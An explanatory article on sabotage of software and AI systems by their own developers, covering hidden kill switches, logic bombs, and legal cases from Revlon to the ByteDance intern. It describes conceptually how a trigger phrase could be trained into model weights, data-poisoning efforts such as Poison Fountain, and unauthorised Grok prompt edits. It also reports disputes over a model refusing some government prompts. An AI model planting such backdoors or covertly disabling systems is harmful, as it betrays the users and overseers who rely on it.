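# Sabotage of AI systems by their own developers: hidden kill commands, recorded cases and the ethics of defensive destruction

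## What counts as sabotage of an AI system by its creator

A person or company that helped build an AI system sabotages it by deliberately disabling or degrading it without permission from those entitled to make that decision. Programmers sabotaged ordinary software long before language models existed, mostly for money or out of a grudge. AI gives saboteurs a new place to hide their changes, because much of what a system does comes from training rather than from code that somebody wrote. Some of the people who build these systems may also come to fear what their customers will do with them, and may commit defensive sabotage, which is sabotage intended to prevent harm.

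In a hypothetical case, an engineer works for a company that makes a language model, a system that produces text and, with the right tools, carries out tasks. She learns that the company will license the model to a government that she believes wants to use it to read private messages and pick out dissidents to arrest. Instead of raising her concerns with her managers or the press, she hides a command in the system that will stop the model from producing anything useful if it ever receives a certain phrase. She tells nobody about it and hopes never to need it.

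What exactly she has done depends on where she put the command, and that takes some explaining.

### Code, weights and training

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic on them. The weights determine how the model behaves, and they come from training rather than being written by a person. They start out more or less random. During training, a computer feeds the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. After an enormous number of these steps, the predictions are good, and the knowledge behind them is stored in the weights in a form that people cannot read directly.

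*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides training into two phases. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from vast amounts of data. In fine-tuning, the existing model is trained further on a smaller set of examples to adapt it to a task or change how it behaves. Developers use fine-tuning to teach a model to decline harmful requests, and someone else who obtains the weights can use it to undo that training.

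Running a model is separate from training it. The operator loads the weights into memory, feeds in text and computes the output, normally without changing the weights. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can therefore run the model without help from the company that trained it.

The engineer can hide her command in the model's weights or in the ordinary code around the model. Suppose the model's output is f(x, w), where x is the input and w the weights. If she uses ordinary code, she makes the program stop when x contains the phrase and return f(x, w) otherwise. The weights don't change. Both the condition and the effect are exact, and the effect can be anything a program can do, such as ending a process or deleting a file. But a colleague who reads the code may notice the line, and a customer who runs the weights with different software won't have the command.

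If she hides the command in the weights, a colleague who opens the file will find billions of numbers and no line of code to notice. She needs new weights, w′, for which f(x, w′) stays close to f(x, w) on ordinary inputs but becomes useless on inputs that contain the phrase. The command then travels with every copy of the model, whatever software runs it. However, it can do less than a command in the code, because a model only produces output. It can spoil or withhold answers, but it can delete files only if someone has given the model a tool for that. Because the command is a learned tendency rather than a rule, the model may also miss the phrase or break down without it, and later fine-tuning may gradually remove the tendency.

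These hiding places require different kinds of access. Vassilev and colleagues separately list control of the source code, the training data and the model's parameters (its weights), and an employee may well have one without the others. For example, a person who prepares training examples may never touch the server code. Outsiders can also control some of the training data, because developers gather much of it from public web pages that anyone can edit. Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that a model learns something its trainers did not intend. A command could also sit in the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places ahead of each user's text, though whoever runs the system can read and replace those instructions.

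### Insiders, logic bombs, viruses and backdoors

The engineer is an insider, but security bodies disagree about when she became one. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats*, a guidance page from the US agency for cyber and infrastructure security, applies the word to anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them, and its examples include the people who develop the organisation's products. On that definition she was an insider on her first day. RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a commentary from a British defence institute, reserves the word for someone who betrays trust by exploiting legitimate access, or by intending to. The wider sense is more useful here, since most people with access never misuse it: an insider is a person with legitimate access to a system who can misuse that access. (The RUSI commentary also argues that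 an AI system can itself be an insider. Sabotage by an AI system is a different subject from sabotage of one.)

Definitions of sabotage vary in breadth too. CISA's definition covers deliberate actions to harm an organisation's physical or virtual infrastructure, from damaging buildings and deleting code to ignoring maintenance procedures. *Categories of Insider Threats*, published by INSA, an American association of intelligence and security professionals, centres on the destruction of electronic or physical property. Neither fits the engineer perfectly. CISA describes intentional insiders as people who act for personal benefit or on a personal grievance, and she has neither motive. It works better to leave motive out and define sabotage as deliberately disabling or degrading a system without the permission of those entitled to decide about it. This leaves open whether a good motive can excuse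 it.

A kill switch is any means of stopping a system on command, whether its makers disclose or hide it. An authorised shutdown is one that the system's owner, its operator or a public authority acting within its powers decides to carry out.

A logic bomb is undisclosed code that does damage when a set condition is met. The official US definition, in NIST's *logic bomb* entry, requires only that someone intentionally insert the code and that it trigger a malicious function. The *logic bomb* entry in the Jargon File, an old glossary of programmers' slang, adds that the code is inserted secretly. Without that requirement, trial software that stops working after thirty days would avoid the label only because nobody considers the expiry malicious.

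Most of the "viruses" that developers are said to have planted are logic bombs. A virus copies itself from one program or machine to others, while a logic bomb stays where its author put it. The security vendor BeyondTrust mixes the terms in its *logic bomb* entry, which uses the phrase "logic bomb virus" and then explains in the next sentence that a logic bomb does not actively propagate. A developer who wants to disable her own product rarely has any reason to write code that spreads, because she is already inside the system she wants to reach. A hidden command also does not become a virus when customers copy the model that contains it, because the customers do the copying.

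"Backdoor" has two meanings that are easily confused. In older usage it is a secret way into a system. In machine learning it is hidden behaviour in a trained model that appears only when a particular input, called the trigger, is present. (The condition that sets off a logic bomb is also called a trigger.) Vassilev and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that returns a label chosen by the attacker whenever a small square of white pixels appears in the picture. The trigger has to be rare in normal use, or people would soon notice something was wrong.

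The engineer's command is a kill switch wherever she puts it. It is also a logic bomb if she puts it in the code, or a backdoor in the machine-learning sense if she puts it in the weights. This kind of backdoor doesn't give her access to the customer's computers, so she still needs someone to enter the phrase into the model.

### Disclosure, authority, reversibility and control

Cases that tend to be grouped together as "sabotage" differ in whether the means are disclosed, whether the act is authorised, whether the effect is reversible, and who runs the system.

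Disclosure and authority do not always go together. An employee who announces on the company's website that she is about to shut down the model, and then does so against orders, has disclosed the act but has no authority for it. If a board of directors approves a secret switch, the switch is authorized within the company but hidden from the customer. Whether an act is sabotage depends on permission, but it is hard to say whose permission counts. With AI systems, it may be the developer's, the customer's or both.

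Sabotage is more serious when the damage cannot be undone, though reversible damage still counts. If a hidden command makes a model stop answering, somebody can get it working again by removing the command or restoring a clean copy. If an engineer deletes the only copy of the weights, the company has to retrain the model from scratch and will not get quite the same model back.

How much a hidden command could add depends on who runs the system. A developer that hosts the model and sells access over the internet can stop serving a customer, so a hidden command is useful only to someone who wants to act without the developer's knowledge.

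When the customer runs the model, the developer may have no way to disable it. The US government argued in 2026 that the AI company Anthropic was a security risk partly because it had backdoor access, in the older sense of a hidden way into a system, to models in military use. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, states that it became undisputed that the company had no such access. Anthropic could not see directly how the Department of War used the model, and the limits in its usage policy were purely contractual. A developer still has some influence, because customers want newer versions. In a parallel case, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that an appeals court gave weight to Anthropic's theoretical ability to push updates.

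An open-weight model is one whose weights are published, so anyone can copy and run it. The developer cannot control other people's computers, and a command in its own server code affects only the copies it runs itself, but a backdoor in the weights affects everyone who runs the model. If the engineer's company published its model, her phrase would work on a hospital's copy as well as the ministry's, even though the hospital had given her no reason to sabotage it.

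### Five test cases

A licence may include a published off switch that lets the company suspend the model if the ministry breaks the terms. If the company uses the switch for that reason, it is an authorised shutdown. The ministry may be furious and may go to court, but it agreed to the switch when it signed. If the engineer, who has no say over the contract, uses the same switch without permission, that is sabotage, even though everyone knew the switch existed.

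**A hidden switch.** The engineer's secret command is a clear case of sabotage, although she could say that she only prepared for it, since the model may work perfectly for years if nobody types the phrase. It seems fair to count the system as degraded from the day she hid the command, because the company is now selling a product that it wrongly believes it controls, and anyone who learns the phrase can use it, including a thief or a rival government. If her managers had ordered the switch, she would not be betraying her employer, but the company would still be preparing to disable, without asking, a system that the customer runs and has paid for.

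Deliberately poor work counts as sabotage, even without hidden code, because the developer degrades the system on purpose and without permission. She might leave errors in the training data or skip tests that would have caught a fault. CISA's definition covers such work because it includes noncompliance with IT procedures, but INSA's emphasis on destruction fits it badly. This kind of sabotage is very hard to prove, since a careless engineer can leave exactly the same bad data, and CISA treats carelessness as a separate, unintentional threat. If the developer openly tells her manager that she will not do the work, that is refusal rather than sabotage, because the manager can give the job to someone else.

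A developer who resigns and leaves the system unchanged has not sabotaged it, even if she was the only person who understood the model and the project collapses without her. She owed the company honest work while she was employed there, but she had no duty to stay permanently. This reasoning would not cover leaving with the only password.

**A model trained to refuse certain tasks** is the disputed case. The developer decides how to train the model, usually tells customers about its limits, and can change them later, so under the definition above it is a product with limits. Customers may disagree, partly because a refusal and a fault can look the same from outside. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that Anthropic's model Claude refused some of its prompts. The agency was using the general commercial version, and the California court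 found no sign in the record that the agency thought anyone had introduced the limits maliciously or even negligently.

American courts have since disagreed over whether building in such limits can make a supplier a security risk. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that an appeals court in Washington held in September 2026 that it can, whatever the supplier's motive, and that the California court had ruled for Anthropic a month earlier under a narrower statute. Even the Washington majority based its decision on the word "manipulate", not "sabotage". The dispute was still open in November, when the government urged the full court not to rehear it, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

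The invented engineer builds a limit if her company decides that the model should refuse to sort citizens by their politics, states this in the licence and has her train it in. If she trains in the same refusal alone and tells no one, she builds a backdoor triggered by the ministry's own request.

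## Programmers and vendors who disabled their own software

Few of the people who disabled ordinary software shared the invented engineer's motive, but their cases are relevant to hers because courts have had to decide whether writing a program, or being owed money by the customer, gives someone the right to shut it down.

### Revenge

Davis Lu wrote software for a company in Beachwood, Ohio, from November 2007 to October 2019. The Justice Department has not named the company, but Security Boulevard's *Developer Sentenced to Four Years for Sabotaging Employer's Systems* (2025) identifies it as Eaton, which makes power management equipment. In 2018 a reorganisation reduced Lu's responsibilities and system access. He then began to sabotage the company's systems, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced*.

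By 4 August 2019, Davis Lu had introduced code that kept starting new threads (tasks that a program runs side by side) without ending them, until the servers crashed or hung. He had also deleted colleagues' profile files and written a kill switch that would lock everybody out if his own account was no longer enabled in Active Directory, the company's register of who may log in. He named the switch "IsDLEnabledinAD", short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory".

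The lockout began automatically when the company disabled Lu's account on 9 September 2019, and it hit thousands of users around the world. The Justice Department puts the company's losses at hundreds of thousands of dollars. According to its announcement, the company placed Lu on leave that day and asked for his laptop. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Ohio writes in *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code* that the company dismissed him. Leave fits better with a job that ended in October. Either way, whoever disabled the account was taking a routine personnel step and presumably had no idea it would trigger the lockout.

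Lu had named other programs "Hakai", a Japanese word for destruction, and "HunShui", a Chinese word for sleep or lethargy. The name "Hakai" is strong evidence that he intended the damage.

The authorities arrested and charged him in April 2021, according to The Hacker News' *Kill-Switch Malware* (2025). In March 2025, after a six-day trial, a federal jury in Cleveland convicted him of intentionally damaging protected computers. He faced up to ten years in prison, according to Legal Newsline's *Texas man convicted for sabotaging employer's computer systems* (2025). On 21 August 2025 Judge Pamela Barker sentenced him to four years in prison and three years of supervised release, with restitution to be decided later. The jury also heard evidence about the crashes and the deleted files, so we can infer little from the verdict about how a jury would treat a hidden switch that had never been triggered.

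Ibrahimshah Shahulhameed, a contractor for Toyota, attacked the company's servers a few hours after his employer fired him on the evening of 23 August 2012, putting several of them out of action. In *United States v. Ibrahimshah Shahulhameed* (2015), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit upheld his conviction, noting that Toyota had traced the attack to his work laptop and user account and that the FBI and an independent investigator had confirmed this. Toyota might have stopped him by cutting off his access immediately, whereas cutting off Lu's access at Eaton triggered the damage there.

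### Intentional damage under US law

The main US federal law on computer crime is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. To convict someone of intentional damage under it, prosecutors must prove that the accused knowingly caused the transmission of a program, information, code or command, and by doing so intentionally damaged a protected computer without authorisation. Protected computers include any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, which in practice means nearly any computer connected to the internet.

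Damage means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. Locking people out of a system for an afternoon counts as damage, even if nothing is deleted. The offence can carry up to ten years in prison if, for example, it causes losses of at least $5,000 within a year. A company that has to pay engineers to find out what went wrong can reach that figure quickly.

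Whether damage is unlawful under the Act depends on whether someone entitled to authorise it had done so, not on who wrote the code, although programmers may well feel that they cannot sabotage something they made themselves. Permission to log in or edit code does not include permission to cause damage. Eaton had given Lu access so that he could do his job, but had never given him permission to crash the servers. Lu also lacked an author's usual claim to his work, because US copyright law normally gives an employer the copyright in what its employees write for it. A vendor that keeps its copyright is in a better position, but it does not own the customer's computer.

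Having written a program is not by itself a defence for disabling it. If the vendor's contract allows it to shut the program down, the customer has authorised the shutdown in advance, and an honest mistake is not intentional damage. A good motive helps less, because a developer who means to make a system stop working intends the damage, even if she does it to prevent harm.

### Payment

One of the earliest known time bombs, which are logic bombs set off by a date, was in Scribe, a text-formatting program that Brian Reid wrote as a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University. In 1979 he sold it to Unilogic, a Pittsburgh software company. Williams reports in *Free as in Freedom* (2002) that Reid wanted a buyer who would keep the program out of the public domain, and that he agreed to add a time bomb that would deactivate freely copied versions after 90 days. Customers who paid Unilogic got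 a code that turned it off.

Scribe soon stopped working for people with legitimate copies. Unilogic gave a free copy to the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) without removing the time bomb or mentioning it. Williams and Stallman (2010), in *Free as in Freedom (2.0)*, describe how the program stopped one day and a programmer named Howard Cannon spent hours searching the compiled code before he found the cause and removed it. He was furious that he had wasted his time on an intentional bug. Richard Stallman, who revised this edition of his own biography, worked at the lab and campaigns against commercial secrecy in software, so he is not a neutral witness. The account is still plausible, because a company could easily forget to remove a time bomb from a free copy.

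Revlon, the cosmetics company, hired Logisticon, a much smaller Silicon Valley firm, to write inventory software for its warehouses in Phoenix, Arizona, and Edison, New Jersey, but complained that the software never worked properly. On 9 October 1990 it told Logisticon that it wanted to cancel the $1.2 million contract and would withhold further payments until Logisticon had fixed the bugs. Early on 16 October, Logisticon dialled into Revlon's computers and disabled the software. The Seattle Times' *Revlon Business Halted After Software Repossessed By Phone* (1990) gives both sides. Logisticon's president, Donald Gallagher, faxed Revlon a few hours later that he had been "forced into using the only leverage available" and that his company could restore the systems within hours of an agreement on payment. Revlon sent hundreds of workers home. Logisticon restored the software three days later.

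Time's *No Payment, No Lipstick* puts the disputed bill at $180,000 and reports Revlon's claim that it had been unable to ship as much as $60 million in goods. Gitter (1993), in *Self-Help Remedies for Software Vendors*, gives a lower figure of $20 million in delayed deliveries. Even on the lower figure, the delayed goods were worth more than a hundred times the bill. They were not lost, however, and a Revlon spokesman said that the shops would not run short. Revlon sued for breach of contract and misappropriation of trade secrets, and accused Logisticon of extortion. Logisticon called the shutdown a repossession and denied destroying any data. The companies settled out of court on undisclosed terms, so no judge ruled on the claims.

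A British magistrate ruled on a similar dispute in 1993, in a case where the defence raised many arguments. Alfred Whitaker, a self-employed consultant, had written a stock control program for a client, who paid for each part of it as it arrived but complained that the program was slow. Whitaker sold him a faster motherboard, but the program was still slow, and the client refused to pay for the board. Whitaker then supplied an update containing a logic bomb that stopped the program from running after 31 May 1992. The client called the police, who charged Whitaker under the Computer Misuse Act 1990.

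The account in the Institution of Analysts and Programmers' *Quarterly Bulletin* (1993) comes from Jim Bates, the prosecution's expert witness. Whitaker's lawyer argued that Whitaker still owned the motherboard, which the client had not paid for, and so had only modified his own machine. The magistrate, Neville White, replied that the whole computer belonged to the client and that any change to it needed the client's authority. The defence also claimed that the software contract was incomplete until the client paid for the board, which would have left Whitaker, as copyright owner, free to block the program. White treated the board as a separate sale, so the client, who had paid for the software, had a permanent right to use it.

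Whitaker had included a way to release the lock, though it didn't work, and his lawyer offered this as proof that he meant the stoppage to be temporary. White held that even a temporary modification was an offence. The lawyer then argued self-defence, calling the lock a "reasonable countermeasure" to protect Whitaker's property. White rejected this because Whitaker had shut off the whole program over a debt of about a tenth of the total price, but he did not say that a countermeasure could never be reasonable.

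The remaining question was what Whitaker had believed. He said he put time locks in all his programs while work was in progress, but Bates had examined an earlier update disk that didn't have one. White did not believe Whitaker and found him guilty. Whitaker received a two-year conditional discharge, which meant no punishment unless he offended again, and was not ordered to pay costs. By then his business had suffered so badly that he was almost out of work.

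Bates's description of the decision as a landmark seems generous, since a magistrates' court does not bind other courts. Parliament has also since rewritten the offence to cover unauthorised acts that are intended to impair a computer's operation or that recklessly risk doing so. Prosecutors must still show that the accused knew the act was unauthorised, so a vendor who honestly believed the client had agreed to a lock would have a better defence than Whitaker did.

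### Electronic self-help

Lawyers call it "self-help" when people enforce their rights without going to court, such as when a lender repossesses a car after the borrower stops paying. In electronic self-help, a vendor remotely disables a program after the customer breaks the contract.

In the early 1990s, vendors had a reasonable legal argument for disabling their software. The Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that American states adopt with variations, allowed a secured creditor (a lender with a claim on particular goods) to take those goods back after a default without going to court, as long as nobody breached the peace. It also let the creditor disable equipment without removing it. Gitter thought the rules on leases helped vendors most, because they let the owner disable leased goods, and taking software back is pointless if the customer can keep a copy.

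The ban on breaching the peace was meant to prevent violence, and Gitter saw little risk of that when a vendor could do everything by telephone. Revlon had given Logisticon its access for developing and testing software, but that did not clearly matter either, because courts had sometimes tolerated trickery in repossessions. In one nineteenth-century case that Gitter cites, creditors got a piano back by posing as piano tuners, and the court let them keep it. Revlon had a better argument under federal computer crime law, which by then penalised people who exceeded their authorised access to a computer, although the clause Gitter cites also required an intent to defraud.

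Vendors also argued that a small firm may not be able to afford a long lawsuit against a company like Revlon, whose annual sales of $3 billion were more than 150 times Logisticon's. They said that if vendors can enforce their contracts cheaply, they can charge everyone less.

Gitter nevertheless concluded that the law should bar self-help in most software disputes. The customer may not know that the vendor can disable the program, and a business that withholds payment because the program doesn't work may suddenly be unable to trade. The damage can spread through networks to companies outside the dispute. Under the rules Gitter describes, a customer in default generally could not recover damages for business lost because of a repossession, so the vendor had little reason to limit the harm.

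The comparison with repossessing a car is also weaker than it looks. A lender who takes back a car can sell it to cover part of the debt, but Logisticon got nothing from Revlon's warehouses that it could sell. The shutdown was useful to Logisticon only because it hurt the rest of Revlon's business, as Gallagher more or less admitted when he called it leverage.

American courts of the time gave great weight to what the customer had agreed to. In 1988 a federal court in Oklahoma issued an injunction against a vendor that had used a "drop-dead device" without telling its client. In 1991 a Missouri appeals court awarded punitive damages against a programmer who used a lockout to enforce a contract, but a federal court in Minnesota ruled for the vendor in another case that year. According to Quimbee's *American Computer Trust Leasing v. Jack Farrell Implement Co*, the customers in the Minnesota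 case were farm-equipment dealers who leased their computers from one company and licensed software from its affiliate. They had stopped paying, and the court found that the contract authorised the vendor to deactivate the software.

English courts have also ruled both for and against suppliers who locked their software. In 2000 the Court of Appeal treated a supplier's time lock as a repudiation, a breach serious enough to let the customer treat the contract as over. According to *Rubicon Computer Systems Limited v United Paints Limited*, a commentary by the law firm Pinsent Masons, the judgment was brief and left much unexplained. In a later dispute, which Pinsent Masons (2018) also describes, the software supplier Reynolds & Reynolds locked a motor dealership out of its customer records over money that the dealership denied owing. The dealership told the High Court that the lock was doing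 irreparable harm to its business, but the court's ruling left it without access.

Gitter preferred on-screen warnings, demonstration copies that expire, and arbitration. A warning lets a customer pay, argue or find another supplier before the software stops working, a chance Revlon did not have.

### Protest and protection

Seth Vargo did not want money. After leaving Chef, a Seattle company whose software helps businesses configure their servers, he still published tools that its customers relied on. In September 2019 he learned from a tweet that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was a Chef customer. He told Motherboard, a technology news site, that he was shocked and at first didn't believe it. Business Insider valued the year-long contract at $95,500.

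Vargo deleted the code for a tool called Chef Sugar from his GitHub account and from RubyGems, the main service for distributing code written in Ruby. In a public statement, which The Daily Dot reproduced, he wrote that he had a "moral and ethical obligation to prevent my source from being used for evil" and apologised to other users for the disruption.

Systems could no longer fetch the missing code. Chef's chief executive, Barry Crist, told employees in an email the company published that the removal had affected production systems at a number of customers (Chef, 2019). The Seattle Globalist reported in *Seattle tech firm to end ICE contracts after developer deletes code* that Chef soon got the systems working again by substituting older versions of the code. It was unclear whether ICE even used the tool, according to a press report quoted in the MetaFilter discussion *A Developer Deletes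 His Code to Protest Its Use by ICE* (2019).

Crist at first defended the contract. A few days later he announced that Chef would not renew its agreements with ICE and Customs and Border Protection when they expired the following year. The outage, the publicity and his own employees may all have helped change his mind, and there is no good way to separate their effects. Vargo seems not to have been prosecuted. A charge of intentional damage would have been hard to prove because he had sent nothing harmful to anyone's computer.

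Brandon Nozaki Miller went further with node-ipc, a package he maintained that lets JavaScript programs exchange messages and that many other packages depend on. In March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, he released versions that estimated a computer's location from its internet address and, if it appeared to be in Russia or Belarus, overwrote files on it with a heart symbol. He later replaced this with code that left a message about peace on the user's desktop. He does not appear to have faced charges, but his code fits the American Act's description of intentional damage much better than Vargo's deletion does, because Russian programmers who installed the update had not agreed to lose their files.

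Terry Childs, a network engineer for the city of San Francisco, had built much of the city's fibre-optic network. In July 2008 he refused to give his superiors the passwords that controlled it, saying that he was protecting the network from people who were not competent to run it. He did not delete or alter anything, and the network kept running throughout, but the city could not administer it. The police arrested him, and he held out in jail for more than a week before giving the passwords to the mayor, Gavin Newsom. In 2010 a jury convicted Childs under California's computer crime law of denying computer services to an authorised user, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison. Lu later received the same sentence under federal law for code that crashed servers and locked out thousands of people. Childs may have been right about his managers, but the city owned the network and had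 the right to decide who ran it.

### Withdrawn code and destructive code

Vargo's protest was less selective than Miller's. Miller tried to choose his targets, while Vargo removed a public tool and so affected anyone whose systems needed to fetch it, whatever they thought of ICE and wherever they were. Miller's method was still much worse for the bystanders it hit. Chef's customers could recover with an old copy of the missing code, but people whose files Miller's code had overwritten needed a backup of those files, which many people don't have.

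Miller's targeting was also imprecise, because an internet address gives a computer's rough location but no information about who is using it. His code could not distinguish a Russian opposition group from a Russian ministry, or either from a foreigner whose connection ran through Moscow. Many people had also installed node-ipc without choosing it, because it came with other software, including a popular tool for building websites.

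Withdrawing code can still do serious harm. Logisticon said that it left Revlon's data alone, but hundreds of people lost days of work. If a hospital depended on the software, a three-day stoppage could be far worse than the loss of some files on a programmer's laptop. The harm depends on how quickly the people affected can get a replacement, and Revlon had none until Logisticon relented. Chef had older copies of Vargo's code, which limited the harm to its customers. But ICE could have used those copies too, so Vargo's protest was unlikely to keep his code out of ICE's hands for long.

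## Recorded cases of AI developers sabotaging or withdrawing AI systems

The cases of Vargo and Miller involved ordinary code. Cases in which developers acted against an AI system are harder to find. The best known, at the Chinese company ByteDance, seems to have begun with a quarrel over computing power.

### The ByteDance intern

ByteDance, which owns TikTok, dismissed an intern, Tian Keyu, in August 2024 for interfering with the training of an AI model. The case became public in October, when posts on Chinese social media described a trainee planting a virus in the company's training system. Fortune (2024) reported that the posts put the damage at up to $10 million. Other rumours involved more than 8,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train AI models. ByteDance confirmed the dismissal but called the rumours "seriously exaggerated", as Mo and Goh reported for Reuters.

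According to Chen, in *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project*, ByteDance accused Tian in an internal disciplinary notice that November of tampering with code to disrupt a research project's training because he was unhappy with how his team allocated resources. TechNode dates the alleged tampering to June and July 2024 and reports ByteDance's claim that it did not affect official projects. ByteDance sued Tian in Beijing for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), plus 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology.

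The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and rejected both ByteDance's 8 million yuan claim and its demand for an apology, according to *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), a report by 凤凰网科技, the technology desk of the Chinese news site Phoenix. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026.

It is unclear whether Tian also lost his wages. Bloomberg's reporters saw a ruling ordering him to forfeit all his wages on top of the 500,000 yuan, according to an earlier Phoenix report, 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). Tian says the 500,000 yuan is itself the sum of his three years' pay and some of the company's legal costs. The full judgment has not been published, so it is also hard to tell how much of ByteDance's account the court accepted.

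On a podcast in October 2026, Tian said that another intern had been taking more than his share of the computing resources and shutting down quieter colleagues' programs, and that complaints to the team's leader had achieved nothing. Tian had GPT, OpenAI's language model, write a program to stall or stop the other intern's jobs, and he used it about five times in ten days. He denied ever being short of GPUs or touching anyone else's experiments. He called his conduct a naive kind of justice and admitted that it was wrong.

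A document that circulated after the podcast gives a very different account and lists former colleagues who vouch for it. *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜, compares the document with Tian's account and the company's. According to the document, the sabotage began in March 2024 with a small image-generation project called LlamaGen. From May the main target was Goku, a video-generation project that was starting to receive more of the GPUs. Goku's training runs broke down every day or two, and later could hardly last three hours. Staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns watching them around the clock.

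The document also alleges that Tian attended the meetings where his colleagues tried to find the fault, and changed his code based on what they planned to check. On 30 July a colleague noticed altered code on a machine that only Tian and its owner had logged in to. Tian said he had just wanted to study the code. The next day another colleague found files in his personal directory that appeared designed to disrupt training.

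No court is known to have endorsed these allegations. 凤凰网科技 looked up three of the people vouching for the document and found that two were joint first authors on the Goku paper, so they were in a position to know what happened to the project. They may still blame Tian for too much. Large training runs often fail without sabotage, and people who have just caught a saboteur will naturally suspect him of causing every earlier unexplained crash. Tian has a new company to protect, for which he has raised nearly $30 million. ByteDance had reason to reassure the public that its main products were safe, and its statement that official projects were unaffected is hard to reconcile with the document if Goku was as important as the former colleagues say.

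Tian admits that he interfered with at least one colleague's training runs, and a court has held, subject to appeal, that he broke his contract. How long the interference lasted, how many projects it affected and how much it cost are in dispute.

His motive is also in dispute. If Tian is telling the truth, he believed he was protecting people from someone who was abusing a shared system, and he took secret action because the person in charge would not act. The invented engineer who hides a command from her managers reasons in a similar way. But Tian gave this explanation publicly two years after he was caught, and Chen cites a report that he had repeatedly denied any wrongdoing while the company investigated. Anyone caught sabotaging a system has a reason to claim a protective motive, and outsiders can rarely check whether the claim is true.

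### A criminal conviction in Beijing

An engineer surnamed Wang did far more lasting damage at another company in Beijing, where he worked in a department that made short AI-generated dramas. In July and August 2024 the company told the department three times to move its data to new servers, and said it would lose its right to use the old ones. Wang acknowledged the messages. On 3 September he logged in to the old servers with his previous account and ordered the deletion of everything in a directory belonging to the AI games department.

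An AI algorithm engineer deleted 89 terabytes of data from their own company's games department over 17 hours before maintenance staff stopped the deletion, according to *AI算法工程師做內鬼 17小時清空公司AI遊戲89TB數據* (2026), a report from the Hong Kong news site 星島頭條. The deleted data included training material that the department had collected over several years and models it had built to generate 3D objects from text and to render images. The department had to stop its research to recover what it could.

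Wang said he had thought nobody needed the data. Prosecutors found messages in which he agreed to let an acquaintance secretly run a model on his employer's computers, and concluded that he was clearing space for it. In one message, sent more than a month after the deletion, he said he would dare to do it again. In March 2026 a court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison for damaging a computer information system and ordered him to pay 204,000 yuan in compensation. He appealed and lost. The Chinese technology site IT之家 described it as Beijing's first criminal case over damage to an AI model in *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026).

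Wang seems to have had no quarrel with the games department or its models. He deleted the models because they were in his way, and he was able to because the company had announced the end of his access but had not removed it. He was an AI developer, but he had not built the models he deleted. The compensation was less than half what the court ordered Tian to pay, although Wang's damage was much more thorough, so awards like these are a poor guide to how much harm a saboteur did.

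### Changed instructions at xAI

In 2025 people at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changed its chatbot Grok without permission but did not disable it. In February users found that Grok's system prompt told it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee who had made the change without asking, and the company reversed it. In May Grok began telling users of the social network X about "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they had asked about something else. xAI said that an unauthorised change to the prompt had violated its policies, but did not say who made it. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review.

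Whether this was sabotage depends on what counts as degrading a system. Grok was clearly a worse product when it answered a question about baseball with a speech about South Africa, but whoever changed the prompt apparently wanted it to keep working and to say something in particular. xAI itself called the change "unauthorised", and outsiders cannot check whether anyone at the company approved it.

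The hypothetical engineer could use the same method to make her model refuse every request. She would need much less access than retraining requires, and the change would reach every user of the hosted model at once. But the change would not last long. Grok's users noticed the strange answers almost immediately, and xAI could fix the problem by restoring the old text.

### Poison Fountain

The organisers of Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, want to damage AI systems in general. They ask website owners to add hidden links to corrupted data, so that the web crawlers AI companies use to collect text from the internet will gather it for training. Futurism, drawing on an earlier report in the technology news site The Register, describes the data as computer code containing logic errors and other bugs. A published experiment in which a small number of documents was enough to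 plant a backdoor in a model helped inspire the project.

The organisers of Poison Fountain say they are motivated by fear of AI. On their website, they endorse the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's view that machine intelligence threatens the human species, and add that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". They have little hope of regulation because the technology has already spread around the world. One of them told The Register that weapons such as Poison Fountain are the only remaining option.

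This is defensive sabotage by the organisers' account, but they are anonymous. The claim that they work for major American AI companies comes from The Register's single source, who belongs to the project and has an obvious reason to make it sound formidable. If the claim is true, some people inside these companies want to damage their employers' products. But anyone with a website can take part, and working at an AI company would help mainly if the organisers used what they knew about how their employers filter data. There is no public evidence that they have.

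There is also no good evidence that the project has damaged any model. When the project launched, Futurism wrote that it was unclear how many websites would join or how easily companies could filter out the bad data. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that poisoning a commercial model is hard because companies filter and review their data before training. Outsiders would also struggle to measure any effect, because models write faulty code even without poisoning, and a company that found poisoned examples in its data would have little reason to announce it.

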